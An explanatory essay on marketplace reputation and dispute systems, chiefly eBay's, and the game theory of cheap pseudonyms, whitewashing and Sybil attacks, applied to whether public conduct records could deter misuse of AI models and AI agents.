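# Marketplace reputation as a way to police misuse of AI models, and why it fails when accounts are cheap to replace

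## How ratings and dispute systems police online marketplaces

A reputation system is a public record of an account's past conduct that others use to decide whether to deal with it. The best-known examples are in online marketplaces, where people need some reason to trust the strangers they send money to. Companies that host AI models or sell online access to them also deal with strangers. Most of their users do nothing wrong, but some use the models to produce scams, harassment or malware, and may return under a new name if the company closes their accounts. Marketplaces have decades of experience with misconduct by strangers, so AI companies might try to borrow their method. Whether it would work depends on how much a bad record hurts its owner and how easily the owner can escape it by opening a new account.

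### The unseen seller

Someone who buys a used camera online usually pays before it arrives, so the seller can send a worse one or nothing. Suing is rarely worth the trouble. Colin Rule, who became eBay's first full-time employee for disputes in 2003, put the average sum in dispute there at $100 in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017). He imagined a purchase with a buyer in Australia, a seller in France and a shipper in China, on an American website whose terms refer to Californian law. Refusing to buy from the seller again is also a weak threat, because most eBay buyers bought only one item from any given seller.

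Later buyers can see complaints on a public record, so a seller who cheats one customer out of $100 risks losing many future sales. That risk can keep the seller honest even if nobody ever sues. This is reputation-based enforcement, which deters misconduct through the loss of future business, without a court or a fine. It works only on sellers who expect to keep selling under the same name.

### How eBay's feedback works

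After a purchase on eBay, the buyer marks the transaction positive, neutral or negative and can write a comment. The buyer also gives the seller one to five stars each for the accuracy of the description, communication, delivery time and postage charges. According to eBay's *Seller ratings*, the buyer normally has 60 days from delivery to do this. Sellers also rate buyers, but eBay's *Feedback and seller ratings* allows them only a positive mark.

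Shoppers then see two figures with the seller's name. One is the percentage of buyers who had a good experience, out of those who left feedback. The other, in brackets, is the number of buyers who left feedback, and clicking on it opens the star ratings. Shoppers need both figures because a perfect score from four buyers is weaker evidence than 99.5% from four thousand. A new account has no score.

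Only about one in three buyers leave a rating, according to eBay (2025). The company now adds a positive rating for buyers who leave none, provided the parcel was tracked, arrived on time and drew no complaint. If the buyer rates the seller later, that rating replaces the automatic one. According to eBay's *Updates to Feedback*, the system began with new sellers in Britain and was extended to other British sellers in April 2025, American sellers that September and Canadian sellers in March 2026. The feedback percentage therefore mixes buyers' opinions with delivery data, and new sellers who ship on time stop looking new sooner.

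Buyers rarely leave bad ratings. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, examined 573,567 eBay transactions from June 2007 and found that 96.8% of buyers' ratings were positive and 1.9% negative. Because ratings vary so little, a seller's standing can depend on a few complaints.

Car dealers on eBay felt the threat of negative comments most. According to Rule, even ten cars was a lot for a dealer to sell in a month, so a negative comment stayed on the front page of the dealer's profile for a long time. Dealers estimated that each one cost them more than a thousand dollars in lost sales. Some buyers admitted that the car matched its description but threatened a negative rating unless the dealer threw in something extra, and more often than not the dealer gave in. The dealers' beliefs about lost sales are weaker evidence than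 sales records or experiments, which economists have also collected, but they explain why the dealers gave in.

### The record that buyers do not see

When eBay decides whether to suspend a seller, it relies mostly on a record other than the seller's public feedback score. It assigns each seller a level (Top Rated, Above Standard or Below Standard) and tells sellers that feedback does not affect it. The level depends largely on "defects", which are sales that the seller cancelled and complaints that the seller failed to settle and then lost. Shoppers cannot see the defect rate.

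eBay's *Seller performance policy* allows defects in at most 2% of transactions, and lost cases in at most 0.3%. A seller with 1,000 sales in the period under review can thus have 20 defective transactions, of which no more than three may be lost cases. For busy sellers the period is three months, for the rest a year. Small sellers get some slack. They can lose two cases whatever the percentage, and the defect rate does not count against them until the defects involve at least five different buyers. This protects an honest beginner from one unlucky week. It also gives every new account a small allowance of failures, though eBay can step in at any time if it detects fraud.

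A seller who falls Below Standard may drop in the search results, wait longer for money from sales and lose the right to advertise on the site. eBay sorts search results by its own ranking, Best Match, unless the shopper chooses otherwise, and eBay's *Get your listings found in search* promises Top Rated sellers better visibility there. eBay usually restricts selling permanently only after two consecutive months Below Standard. It can extend the restrictions to the seller's related accounts and may also stop the seller from registering a new one.

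Even within one company, a seller's record does not carry over to every market. eBay runs separate programmes for buyers in the United States, in Britain and Ireland, in the German-speaking countries and in the rest of the world. eBay's *Global seller performance policy* says that a seller can be Top Rated in one and only Above Standard in another.

### What happens to a complaint

Online dispute resolution means settling complaints between parties through a platform's own online procedure. eBay needed one because it had so many disputes. By Rule's figures, only about 1% of purchases caused a problem, but around 2015 that came to more than 60 million disputes a year. A thousand mediators could not have resolved that many, so software had to handle most of them.

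Rule's team built the procedure in three stages. First, software helped the complaining party work out what had gone wrong and what might fix it. Buyer and seller then negotiated through the site. If they could not agree, eBay or its payment provider, PayPal, decided the case. Either side could move the case to the next stage without the other's consent, because a seller who had already been paid might otherwise have stalled indefinitely.

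The order is much the same today. Under eBay's *Manage returns, missing items, and refunds for sellers*, the buyer reports the problem and the seller has three business days to resolve it. For a missing parcel, the seller provides tracking that proves delivery or refunds the buyer. For a faulty item, the seller offers a refund or a replacement and pays the return postage. If they haven't agreed after three days, either of them can ask eBay to decide. A seller who loses can appeal within 30 days by sending new evidence, such as photographs. If a seller ignores a return request, eBay may refund the buyer and later recover the money from the seller.

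Ratings influence this procedure before anyone decides the case. Sellers want to avoid a bad rating, while buyers usually have much less to fear from one. Rule's team found that the first message usually set the tone for the rest of the exchange, so they had buyers open a case by filling in forms and gave sellers, who had the stronger reason to be polite, the first chance to write freely.

The refund, by contrast, depends little on reputation. eBay can order it because it acts as an intermediary between buyer and seller and has access to the seller's money. This power over payments probably produces some of the good behaviour that people credit to ratings, so a system that copies only the ratings may work less well.

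### Tying disputes to reputation

An outside company, SquareTrade, handled many of eBay's early disputes. It grew out of a pilot that Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts, ran with eBay in 1999. Calliess (2006) described its procedure in *Online Dispute Resolution*. In the first stage, which was free, both parties answered multiple-choice questions and software suggested settlements. If that failed, either party could pay $20 for a human mediator, who could recommend an outcome but not impose one.

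SquareTrade therefore used a seal to make sellers cooperate. Sellers could show it in their listings if they promised in advance to take complaints through the procedure, negotiate in good faith and keep any agreement they reached. If a seller broke the promise, SquareTrade could withdraw the seal and the buyer could leave negative feedback. SquareTrade also advertised the seal as a sign of an identity check, which ties an account to a real person or company through documents, a selfie, a payment method or company records.

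About 80% of cases ended in a settlement, according to Calliess, and SquareTrade reported that the parties kept to the terms in 98% of those. The 98% figure is less impressive than it looks because it comes from the company and leaves out everyone who never agreed to a settlement, a group that probably includes the worst sellers.

eBay also experimented with letting people undo bad marks. From 2004 a buyer and a seller who had made up could withdraw their ratings of each other. The comments stayed on the page but no longer counted towards the score, as Edwards and Theunissen (2007), in *Creating Trust and Satisfaction Online*, explained. The idea was to reward sellers for putting things right. But sellers could still rate buyers negatively at that time, and this gave them a bargaining chip: a seller could answer a bad mark with another, deserved or not, and then offer to trade the two away.

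Bolton and colleagues found signs of this in their 2007 data. Sellers who had retaliated against a negative rating asked for withdrawal in 39% of cases, compared with 16% for sellers who had not rated the buyer. Retaliating did not seem to help, though, since those requests succeeded less often. The buyers may have been too angry to cooperate, or sellers who retaliate may be bad at making peace, but the sales data were not enough to tell which. Within about four months, 16% of buyers' negative ratings, some of the most useful information on the site, had dropped out of the scores, many of them through mutual withdrawal. eBay abolished mutual withdrawal in 2008, when it also moved to an effectively one-sided system in which buyers rate sellers.

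eBay chose a different remedy for the car dealers. If an outside reviewer decided that a rating was unfair, the rating stopped counting, but the comment stayed visible with a note beside it. Filing a case cost $130. Rule said eBay designed it this way because the fee made sellers selective about which cases they filed, and because shoppers could still see how often a seller had gone to the reviewers to clean up its record.

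### A low score, a lost dispute and a closed account

A bad seller on eBay can face three kinds of punishment. Buyers can lower the seller's public score, but the seller can go on trading and keeps the money from the bad sale. If eBay rules against the seller in a dispute, the seller has to give a refund, and the loss is added to a count that shoppers cannot see. eBay can also close the account, which stops all sales under that name.

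A seller's public rating can differ from their standing with the platform. A seller with a good public score can fall Below Standard by cancelling too many orders, and a seller whom buyers rate poorly can stay in business by refunding everyone who complains. Unresolved disputes can also prolong restrictions imposed for other reasons. In a complaint that reached Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, a seller, Mr M, had promptly sent the documents eBay asked for, but eBay would not lift its restriction because some buyers' disputes were still open. It later suspended him.

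These penalties also differ in what happens when the seller opens a new account. The score and the count of lost disputes stay with the old account. Its closure doesn't affect the new account unless eBay recognises the person behind it. Only a refund that eBay has already collected is a permanent loss to the seller.

### Where people get AI models

A hosting platform is a site where people upload models or add-ons for others to download or run. The best known, Hugging Face, held over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023 (Gorwa and Veale, 2024, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*). Large companies and amateurs both upload models there. The ten most downloaded at the time included Meta's LLaMA and a speech-recognition model that a Brazilian doctoral student had adapted.

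An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. An API platform runs a model on its own computers and answers requests from customers' software. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access this way. Because every request passes through the company's machines, the company can watch for abuse and cut a customer off. A platform that hosts models for download can't do either once someone has downloaded the model.

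On both kinds of platform, developers make or modify models or add-ons, and deployers offer them to users in products, though many companies do both. For example, a student who adapts an image model and uploads it is a developer, and a firm that builds a photo app on that model is a deployer.

Most of these platforms and developers publish rules on use. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers of large general-purpose models and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Disinformation and harassment appeared in 26 policies each, and child sexual abuse material, discrimination and invasion of privacy in 21 each, while only seven explicitly mentioned weapons. Anthropic's policy listed 69 forbidden uses, while that of Writer, a smaller company, listed 14. Hosting platforms were less thorough, and two of the eleven that Gorwa and Veale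 surveyed in November 2023 had no content policy.

Developers and hosting platforms have few penalties available. A developer can limit how many requests a customer makes or ban the account, and a hosting platform can take a model down. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and popular YouTuber, trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful message board and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Its chief executive first proposed leaving the model up with more warnings and without the features that made it easy to try, but the staff eventually blocked all access.

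Outsiders learn little about how companies apply these rules. Klyman's shorter version of *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. If one company bans a customer for running scams, that customer can therefore go to another company with no public record against them.

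### The proposal and two ways around it

The proposal is to give developers and deployers a public conduct record that affects their access and how much business they get. Platforms might record confirmed rule breaches, model removals and the outcomes of complaints. An account with a long clean record could get higher usage limits or more capable models, and one with a poor record would get less. Businesses could check a supplier's record before signing a contract. Customers could not be the only source of entries, as they are on eBay, because much misuse of AI causes third-party harm, meaning harm to someone who is neither the customer nor the supplier and so leaves no rating. For example, a pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice has no account on the platform that supplied the voice.

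Such a record works only if it stays attached to the person who earned it. Most online accounts are cheap pseudonyms, names that their owners can replace at little or no cost, and this allows two kinds of evasion.

A reset, which researchers also call whitewashing, means leaving an account with a bad record and returning under a new one. For example, a customer banned from an API platform for mass-producing scam messages might return the next day with a new account and a blank record. The restart cost discourages this. It is everything a person loses or goes through when moving to a new account, including fees, waiting time, checks and lost standing. It may include dues, the worse treatment newcomers accept until they build a good record. A platform could also demand a stake, which is money the customer deposits in advance and forfeits if misconduct is proven. Game theorists have proved that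 cooperation weakens when resets are free.

In a Sybil attack, one person runs many accounts that appear to belong to independent people. The owner of a harmful add-on might use fifty such accounts to praise it, so that visitors to the hosting platform see what look like fifty satisfied users. The owner runs these accounts at the same time to create a good reputation, rather than to escape a bad one.

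A reset lets an offender escape punishment, while a Sybil attack corrupts the information everyone else relies on, so a remedy for one may do little about the other. Dues discourage people from abandoning an established account, but they are not much of an obstacle to someone who has had fifty accounts open for years. An identity check that limited each person to one account would hinder both, but it would require every honest user to prove who they are.

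## What game theory says when anyone can start again under a new name

A court that cannot seize money can still get people to pay, as long as traders check its records before dealing with each other. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) worked out when this is possible, using the medieval trade fair as their setting. A merchant might sell bad cloth to a stranger and then leave for a distant town, beyond the reach of local officials, and the two might never meet again.

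### A judge without police

In their model, a judge called the Law Merchant keeps records and hears disputes. Before a trade, each merchant can pay a fee to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments. The two then trade, honestly or not. A merchant whose partner cheated can complain to the judge, at some cost, but only if he asked about the partner beforehand. If the complaint is justified, the judge awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, and the judge then adds the unpaid judgment to a permanent record.

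Refusing to pay a judgment is expensive because nobody deals honestly with a merchant who has one unpaid. This threat works only if merchants check the record, and each would rather leave the expense of checking to the others. The judge therefore hears complaints only from merchants who checked, which gives every merchant a selfish reason to check.

The damages must be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating and make a complaint worth bringing, but small enough that a cheat would rather pay than lose his future trade. In one of the paper's examples, an honest trade earns each merchant 1, while cheating an honest partner earns 7. Asking the judge costs a third of the honest profit from each trade, leaving two-thirds. Merchants value each trade at 90% of the one before it, so all future trades together are worth nine times two-thirds, or 6. A judgment of 6 cancels the cheat's extra gain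 of 7 minus 1, and is just worth paying to keep his future trade. Half of the payment is lost in the transfer, and the 3 that reaches the victim just covers the cost of complaining.

The merchants need to know only whether a trading partner has an unpaid judgment. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, regarded this small need for information as the key result. But the judge must be honest. Milgrom and colleagues considered a judge who demands bribes by threatening to report debts that do not exist. Merchants can refuse if they expect that anyone who pays once will have to pay again, and a judge who then carries out the threat loses fees. Bribes from merchants who want to hide real debts looked harder to prevent.

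The history behind the model is doubtful. Kadens argued in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that medieval merchants had little need for their own specialised law, and according to Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), the fairs had public courts and no private judges. The model's logic does not depend on whether private judges existed.

The judge's record lists only debtors, so merchants treat a newcomer the same as someone with a long history of honest trades. This is harmless as long as everyone keeps the same name, but a debtor who could return under a new one would no longer be on the list.

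### Why a fixed name keeps people honest

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when players can change names whenever they like. In their model, a large number of players meet in random pairs, round after round. In each meeting a player either cooperates or defects, which is the game theorist's word for cheating. The player's payoff depends on what both of them do:

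| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the partner does, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, yet if both players defect, both get 0. Each defection lowers the pair's combined payoff by 1, from 2 when both cooperate to 0 when both defect. The average payoff across all players therefore measures how well the community is doing, with 1 meaning that everyone cooperates and 0 that everyone defects.

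After each round, a share α of the players leaves at random and newcomers replace them. A player stays for 1/α rounds on average, or ten rounds if α is 0.1. Everyone can look up the full history of any name, including what its partners did, but nobody can see who is using it.

If names are fixed, the players could follow a simple rule: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who kept to the rule in the last round, and defect against anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 immediately. In the next round the partner defects, which lowers the offender's payoff by 2 (from 1 to −1, or from 2 to 0). The offender remains for that round with probability 1 − α, so the expected loss is 2(1 − α). This is at least as large as the gain of 1 whenever α is at most 1/2, meaning that players stay for two rounds or more on average.

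The rule is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to break it. Everyone cooperates and the average payoff is 1. The punishment lasts only one round, so an honest mistake does little damage.

### What free names change

If new names are free, the expected loss from defecting falls from 2(1 − α) to zero. The offender defects, takes a new name and meets partners who cooperate with newcomers. The other players are as ready to punish as before, but the offender no longer uses the name they would punish.

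One way round this is to punish everybody. The players could agree to cooperate until someone defects and then all defect for ever, so a new name would not protect the offender. An offender would gain 1 once and then lose 1 in every later round. There are (1 − α)/α later rounds on average, so the threat works under the same condition as before, that α is at most 1/2. In theory, the average payoff is again 1.

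A rule that ends all cooperation after a single defection fails because people make mistakes. They press the wrong key, or their connection drops and their partner takes it for cheating. In a community of 10,000 where one move in 1,000 goes wrong, about ten people defect by accident in the first round, and nobody ever cooperates again. Limiting the punishment to a few rounds does not help in so large a group, because new accidents happen in almost every round. A single malicious person could also set off the collapse for fun.

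*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves a related result for anonymous communities. If some players take the same action whatever happens, and their number is suitably uncertain, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is impossible. Collective punishment is therefore a poor way to police a platform with many users.

### How dues restore cooperation

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is to treat newcomers worse than established players, whom they call veterans. Two veterans cooperate with each other, and so do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer has to cooperate but the veteran sometimes defects. A newcomer who accepts these dues for one round becomes a veteran. A veteran who defects at any other time loses that standing and does best to start again as a newcomer under a new name.

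A public random signal determines when veterans charge dues, so everyone can tell a veteran who is collecting dues from one who is cheating. Let q be the share of meetings between a veteran and a newcomer in which the veteran charges dues. The community wants the smallest q that deters cheating, since every defection lowers its total payoff by 1.

A veteran who cheats gains 1. With probability 1 − α the cheat is still around in the next round, now as a newcomer, and loses in one of two ways:

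- With probability 1 − α the cheat meets a veteran, who charges dues with probability q. The cheat gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2.
- With probability α the cheat meets a newcomer. A veteran could have charged that newcomer dues with probability q and earned 2 instead of 1, so the cheat loses 1.

The expected loss is (1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α], which simplifies to q(1 − α)(2 − α). This loss must be at least 1, so the smallest q that works is 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]. This formula and the next one hold in the limit of many players and few errors.

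The average payoff follows from counting defections. A player picked at random is a veteran with probability 1 − α, meets a newcomer with probability α and charges dues with probability q. The product of the three is α/(2 − α), the share of players who defect in a round. Each defection lowers the total payoff by 1, so the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α).

If α is 0.1, veterans charge dues in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers and the average payoff is about 0.947. A newcomer loses about 1.05 in the first round, which makes that round worth roughly nothing. About half of this comes back later, when the player is a veteran and collects dues from others. The formulas give these results for other rates of turnover:

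| Share of players leaving each round | Average stay | Meetings in which veterans charge newcomers dues | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 rounds | 51% | 0.995 |
| 10% | 10 rounds | 58% | 0.947 |
| 20% | 5 rounds | 69% | 0.889 |
| 25% | 4 rounds | 76% | 0.857 |

In every row, each player loses a little more than half a point to dues over a whole stay. That loss is trivial over 100 rounds but substantial over four. If more than about 38% of players left each round, even imposing dues at every opportunity would not be enough, because too few cheats would stay to face them.

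Real communities give newcomers worse terms than members with a reputation. When Friedman and Resnick wrote, some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods but sent them to established buyers at once. Among people who traded cards for the game Magic by post, the trader without a reputation had to send cards first and hope the other would send theirs in return.

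Suspicion can also do harm that the payoffs do not include. Friedman and Resnick cited newspaper reports about online support groups. One woman invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend, and when the group found out, she joined other groups with new stories. In a group for parents of premature babies, a girl who called herself Kim deceived about 400 members for months. Afterwards, the members agreed to provide information so a coordinator could verify that they were such parents, and the atmosphere put some newcomers off.

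### Why no other rule does much better

Dues seem unfair because they fall almost entirely on genuine newcomers who have done nothing wrong, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no rule can do substantially better.

Their theorem assumes that new names are free and that α is below 0.3, so that players stay for more than about three rounds on average. Players leave at random and cannot foresee when. Each move goes wrong with a small probability ε, and each player accidentally loses their name with probability ε after every round. For any average payoff above 1 − α/(2 − α), no equilibrium reaches that payoff if ε is small enough and the population is large enough compared with 1/ε.

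The proof rests on two ideas. First, veterans must on average expect to do better than newcomers, by enough to outweigh the gain of 1 from cheating and returning under a new name. Second, the least wasteful way to create this gap is for veterans to defect against newcomers, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran. If newcomers are instead limited to small transactions until they have built a record, nobody gets the value they forgo. Low usage limits for new API accounts would work the same way. In this model they waste more than defection against newcomers does, though they might still be the better choice for other reasons.

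The community could also try to impose dues only when someone has recently cheated. This helps a little in a small group. But in the community of 10,000 with one error per 1,000 moves, a round without an error happens only about once in 22,000 rounds, so newcomers would practically always face dues. More elaborate versions fail for a similar reason. In a large, noisy group, one person's decision to cheat hardly changes what the group observes, so it can have little effect on how the group treats the next newcomers.

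With fixed names, the average payoff is at least 1 − 2ε, which is 0.998 at the same error rate. The difference between this and 0.947 is the "social cost" in the paper's title. Cooperation largely survives when people can change names freely, since 0.947 is still close to 1. But the community can no longer rely on bad records to keep people honest. It has to make good records valuable, which it can do only by giving less to people who do not have one yet.

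### Charging for a name

A community can also charge an explicit entry fee for each new name. The fee discourages people from starting over in the same way, but lets veterans treat newcomers well. A fee is better than a tedious registration form because someone else can use the money, while the time spent on the form is wasted.

In principle the community could share the fees among its members, so that someone who registers only once gets their money back on average. Friedman and Resnick pointed out that people might then stay just to collect the payments, and that those who expect a short stay would not recover what they paid. Both problems disappear if the operator keeps the money or gives it to charity, but the fee then keeps some people out.

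Their example has two groups of players, who value money differently. A unit of money is worth 1 point to a poor player and 0.01 to a wealthy one. Again α is 0.1, so a full stay is worth about 10 points. Cheating gains 1 point, and the cheat has to pay for a new name with probability 0.9, so a fee deters a player only if it is worth at least 1.11 points to them. A fee of 1.11 units is enough to deter poor players. Deterring wealthy players takes a fee of 111 units, which is more than ten times what a poor player can hope to gain from taking part, so any fee that deters the wealthy shuts out the poor.

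Dues have the same weakness if some players gain more from the game than others. Honest people would get a stake back, but somebody would have to decide who had misbehaved, which isn't necessary with entry fees.

### One name for life

The last remedy in the paper lets people commit to a single name. A trusted intermediary issues what Friedman and Resnick call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, at most one per person in each community. Players can still use ordinary names, but everyone defects against those, which gives honest players good reason to take the special kind. The simple rule for fixed names then works again. Newcomers get full cooperation and pay no entry fee, and the average payoff returns to 1, apart from the effect of errors.

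The intermediary does not need to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explained this with an envelope. The applicant writes her chosen pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which she can then take out and use to prove that she has only one such pseudonym. Cryptographers can do the same with numbers, using blind signatures. The applicant should wait a while before using the pseudonym, since the intermediary could otherwise guess that the newest name belongs to the latest applicant.

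Anonymity and accountability are therefore more compatible than they look, but the scheme depends on a rigorous identity check. The intermediary must first establish that each applicant is a real person who has not applied before. Someone could still get several identifiers by borrowing other people's identities, though Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be reluctant to lend theirs.

The community also has to decide how widely one identifier should apply. It could cover eBay's auctions of Beanie Babies (collectable soft toys), all of eBay, or every auction site. A wider scope makes a bad record follow its owner to more places, but it also links activities that people may have good reason to keep apart, such as selling sex toys and selling children's toys.

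### Whether cheats would spread

Friedman and Resnick asked whether anyone could gain by breaking a rule that everyone else follows. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked which kinds of behaviour spread if the more successful ones attract more followers. They began with tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating with strangers and then copying whatever the partner did last. When names are fixed and players have a good chance of meeting again, no other strategy can invade a population that plays tit-for-tat.

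If names are free, whitewashers can spread among tit-for-tat players. They defect every time and change their name after every meeting, so each partner takes them for a stranger. In the paper's example, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 and mutual cooperation earns 3. Whitewashers get 5 in every round while the tit-for-tat players get 3 from each other, so the whitewashers multiply. The players cannot stop this by cooperating with strangers less often, unless they stop cooperating with strangers altogether.

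Charging for new names can stop these whitewashers. If the chance of another round is 90%, tit-for-tat withstands them once a new name costs more than about 2.2 points. The fee has to be slightly more than the 2 points they gain by defecting because they pay it again only if there is another round.

Feldman and Chuang's second model is closer to a public reputation system. In each meeting, one player can give something up to help the other, and everyone has a score that shows whether they helped the last time they had the chance. Some players, called discriminators, help people with a good score and help strangers with probability p. The rest, called whitewashers, never help and are always strangers. Discriminators can win only if p is below one half, but this threshold depends on the starting conditions. If everyone begins with a good score, discriminators can help strangers more often and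 still win. If everyone begins with a bad score, whitewashers always win.

In Feldman and Chuang's model, caution towards strangers greatly reduces the average payoff. Once the whitewashers have gone, that payoff is proportional to p, so a community that helps strangers 40% of the time gets only 40% of what it would get by always helping them. Friedman and Resnick's dues reduce the payoff by about 5% at α = 0.1. Much of the difference comes from the design of the record. In Feldman and Chuang's model, a player who refuses to help a stranger gets a bad score, even if the refusal was sensible, and other players then refuse to help that player. Friedman and Resnick's veterans, by contrast, keep their good standing when they charge dues.

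### What the record has to show

Dues thus require a record that shows the circumstances of a defection, including whom it was against. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, studied simpler records that contain only a player's own past actions. They found that if players can erase these records, the only strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who departs from the rule does worse) is for everyone always to defect. A count of complaints alone may therefore be too little information when people can start afresh.

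It also matters whether people can erase part of a record. Friedman and Resnick's players lose their good marks along with their bad ones when they start again, which discourages veterans from doing so. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) examined players who can remove single entries and keep the rest. Those who expect to stay for a very long time then almost never cooperate. Bad behaviour never makes their record worse, because they can always delete the latest entry. Cooperation is worthwhile only while it improves the record, and after a limited number of good marks there is too little left to gain.

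Pei was thinking partly of firms that persuade customers to take down bad reviews. eBay once gave sellers a limited form of this power by letting a buyer and seller agree to withdraw their ratings of each other. Pei's result suggests that letting established accounts remove bad ratings could do more damage than letting them start again with no record.

### What the models leave out

Friedman and Resnick assumed that the public history is accurate and complete, and set aside whether players report truthfully. Real ratings can be missing or false. Pei showed that adding entries can be as harmful as erasing them. If players can give themselves extra marks and the record is also prone to error, then once again players who expect to stay for a very long time almost never cooperate.

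Friedman and Resnick also did not allow for Sybil attacks. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric reputation score can withstand them. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of who rated whom and treats all accounts alike. Someone with enough accounts could copy the whole network of ratings, and the copied accounts would get the same scores as the originals. Scores that start from particular trusted accounts can resist this under certain conditions.

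The random departures are another simplification. Friedman and Resnick's players never know which round will be their last, so they always have some future to protect. A person who needs an account for a single fraud and then plans to leave has nothing to lose by defecting, a problem Friedman and Resnick acknowledged. They also allowed for malicious players, who enjoy doing harm and are not deterred by dues or records, but only as a small source of disruption that the rest of the community has to survive.

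For AI misuse, the most serious omission from these models is harm to third parties. In all of them the victim is the other player, who knows what happened and can report it. When a customer uses a language model to write scam messages, the platform gets its fee and the customer gets the text, so each has cooperated with the other. A community could have a perfect average payoff of 1 while its members defraud outsiders. The Law Merchant would not hear the victim's complaint, because he listens only to merchants who asked about their partner before trading.

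Punishment would also be harder to organise. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who punishes an offender by defecting gets a payoff 1 higher than by cooperating, so players already have an incentive to punish. A platform that turns away a paying customer loses revenue, and it may gain nothing if that customer harms only outsiders. Even with a complete and accurate record of misuse, companies would need some further reason to act on it.

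Finally, the gain from cheating in Friedman and Resnick's model is always 1, the same as the profit from one honest meeting. A single misuse of a powerful AI model could be worth far more than that to the person responsible. An established account might also be able to do more damage than a new one, a possibility that *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes in a later model for AI agents. Dues large enough to stop a seller from cheating a buyer out of $100 may be far too small to deter such misuse.

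## How costly a fresh start must be

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a newcomer gains as much from cheating as a veteran does. Gatta and colleagues let the gain grow with the cheat's reputation. They modelled AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks for customers and may handle the customers' money. Customers entrust more to an agent with a better record, so its operator has more future income to lose by cheating but can also take more in a single betrayal before starting again under a new name.

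### Two measures of standing

In the model, an agent's record has a score, F, which measures how good its ratings are, and a depth, M, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both range from 0 to 1. Together they determine v, the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in each period. In the paper's numerical examples, v = √(FM), so an agent with a perfect score but a depth of only 0.04 gets a fifth of the maximum business.

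In each period the operator either works honestly or betrays the customers. Honest work earns a fee, and careful work costs more but improves later ratings. An operator who betrays the customers keeps part of the business they entrusted to it, and the agent then continues with a worse record or no record.

A market can also require agents to put up a stake. *Mitigating Challenges in Ethereum's Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2024) states the usual principle that corrupting a system should cost an attacker far more than the attacker could earn from it. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the stake is a fixed share of the business an agent handles, so it grows as customers entrust the agent with more.

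### When a single betrayal pays

Whether a betrayal pays within one period depends on six quantities. The last column gives values for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Business entrusted to the agent in this period | 1 |
| θ | Share of that business the operator can take by betraying customers | 0.5 |
| f | Fee for honest work, as a share of the business | 0.05 |
| κS | Stake, as a share of the business | to be found |
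| a | Cost of tying up the stake for one period, as a share of the stake | 0.02 |
| κR | Direct cost of restarting, apart from lost standing | 0 or 0.3 |

A betrayal brings in θv, but the operator forfeits the stake and pays to restart. Honest work brings in the fee, less the cost of tying up the stake. Betrayal is the better choice for this period if

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0.

This leaves out the cost of doing the work well, which a cheat avoids, so the real temptation is slightly greater.

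If restarting is free, the condition in the example becomes 0.45 − 0.98κS > 0, and a stake of about 0.46 of the business handled removes the temptation. If restarting costs 0.3, a stake of about 0.15 is enough.

The restart cost is fixed, so it matters less as the business grows. With a restart cost of 0.3, no stake is needed if the agent's business is below about 0.67, but at a business of 10 the required stake is back up to 0.43. A registration fee or identity check that costs everyone the same is therefore least effective against the operators who can take the most.

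### What future income changes

The one-period condition leaves out the fees an honest operator would earn in later periods. Gatta and colleagues added these with a discount factor, β, the value today of 1 unit of income in the next period. If β is 0.9, an endless series of equal fees is worth ten times one fee.

The result is easiest to see if records barely change. An honest agent then handles the same business forever, and without a stake its fees are worth f/(1 − β) per unit of business. A betrayal takes θ per unit, once. A better record therefore makes betrayal more tempting if θ is the larger amount, and gives the operator more reason to stay honest if f/(1 − β) is larger. In the example above, the two are equal when β is 0.9, because ten fees of 0.05 add up to the 0.5 that a betrayal takes. An operator with a lower β, who cares less about the future, becomes more dangerous as the agent's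 reputation improves.

In one of the paper's numerical cases, θ is 0.7, f is 0.06, β is 0.9, a restart costs 0.05, and a new agent gets 1% of the maximum business. Lifetime fees are worth 0.6 per unit, less than the 0.7 from a betrayal. With frozen records and no stake, the formula puts the dividing line at about 45% of the maximum business. Only agents above that line, who are the best regarded, do better by cheating than by staying honest.

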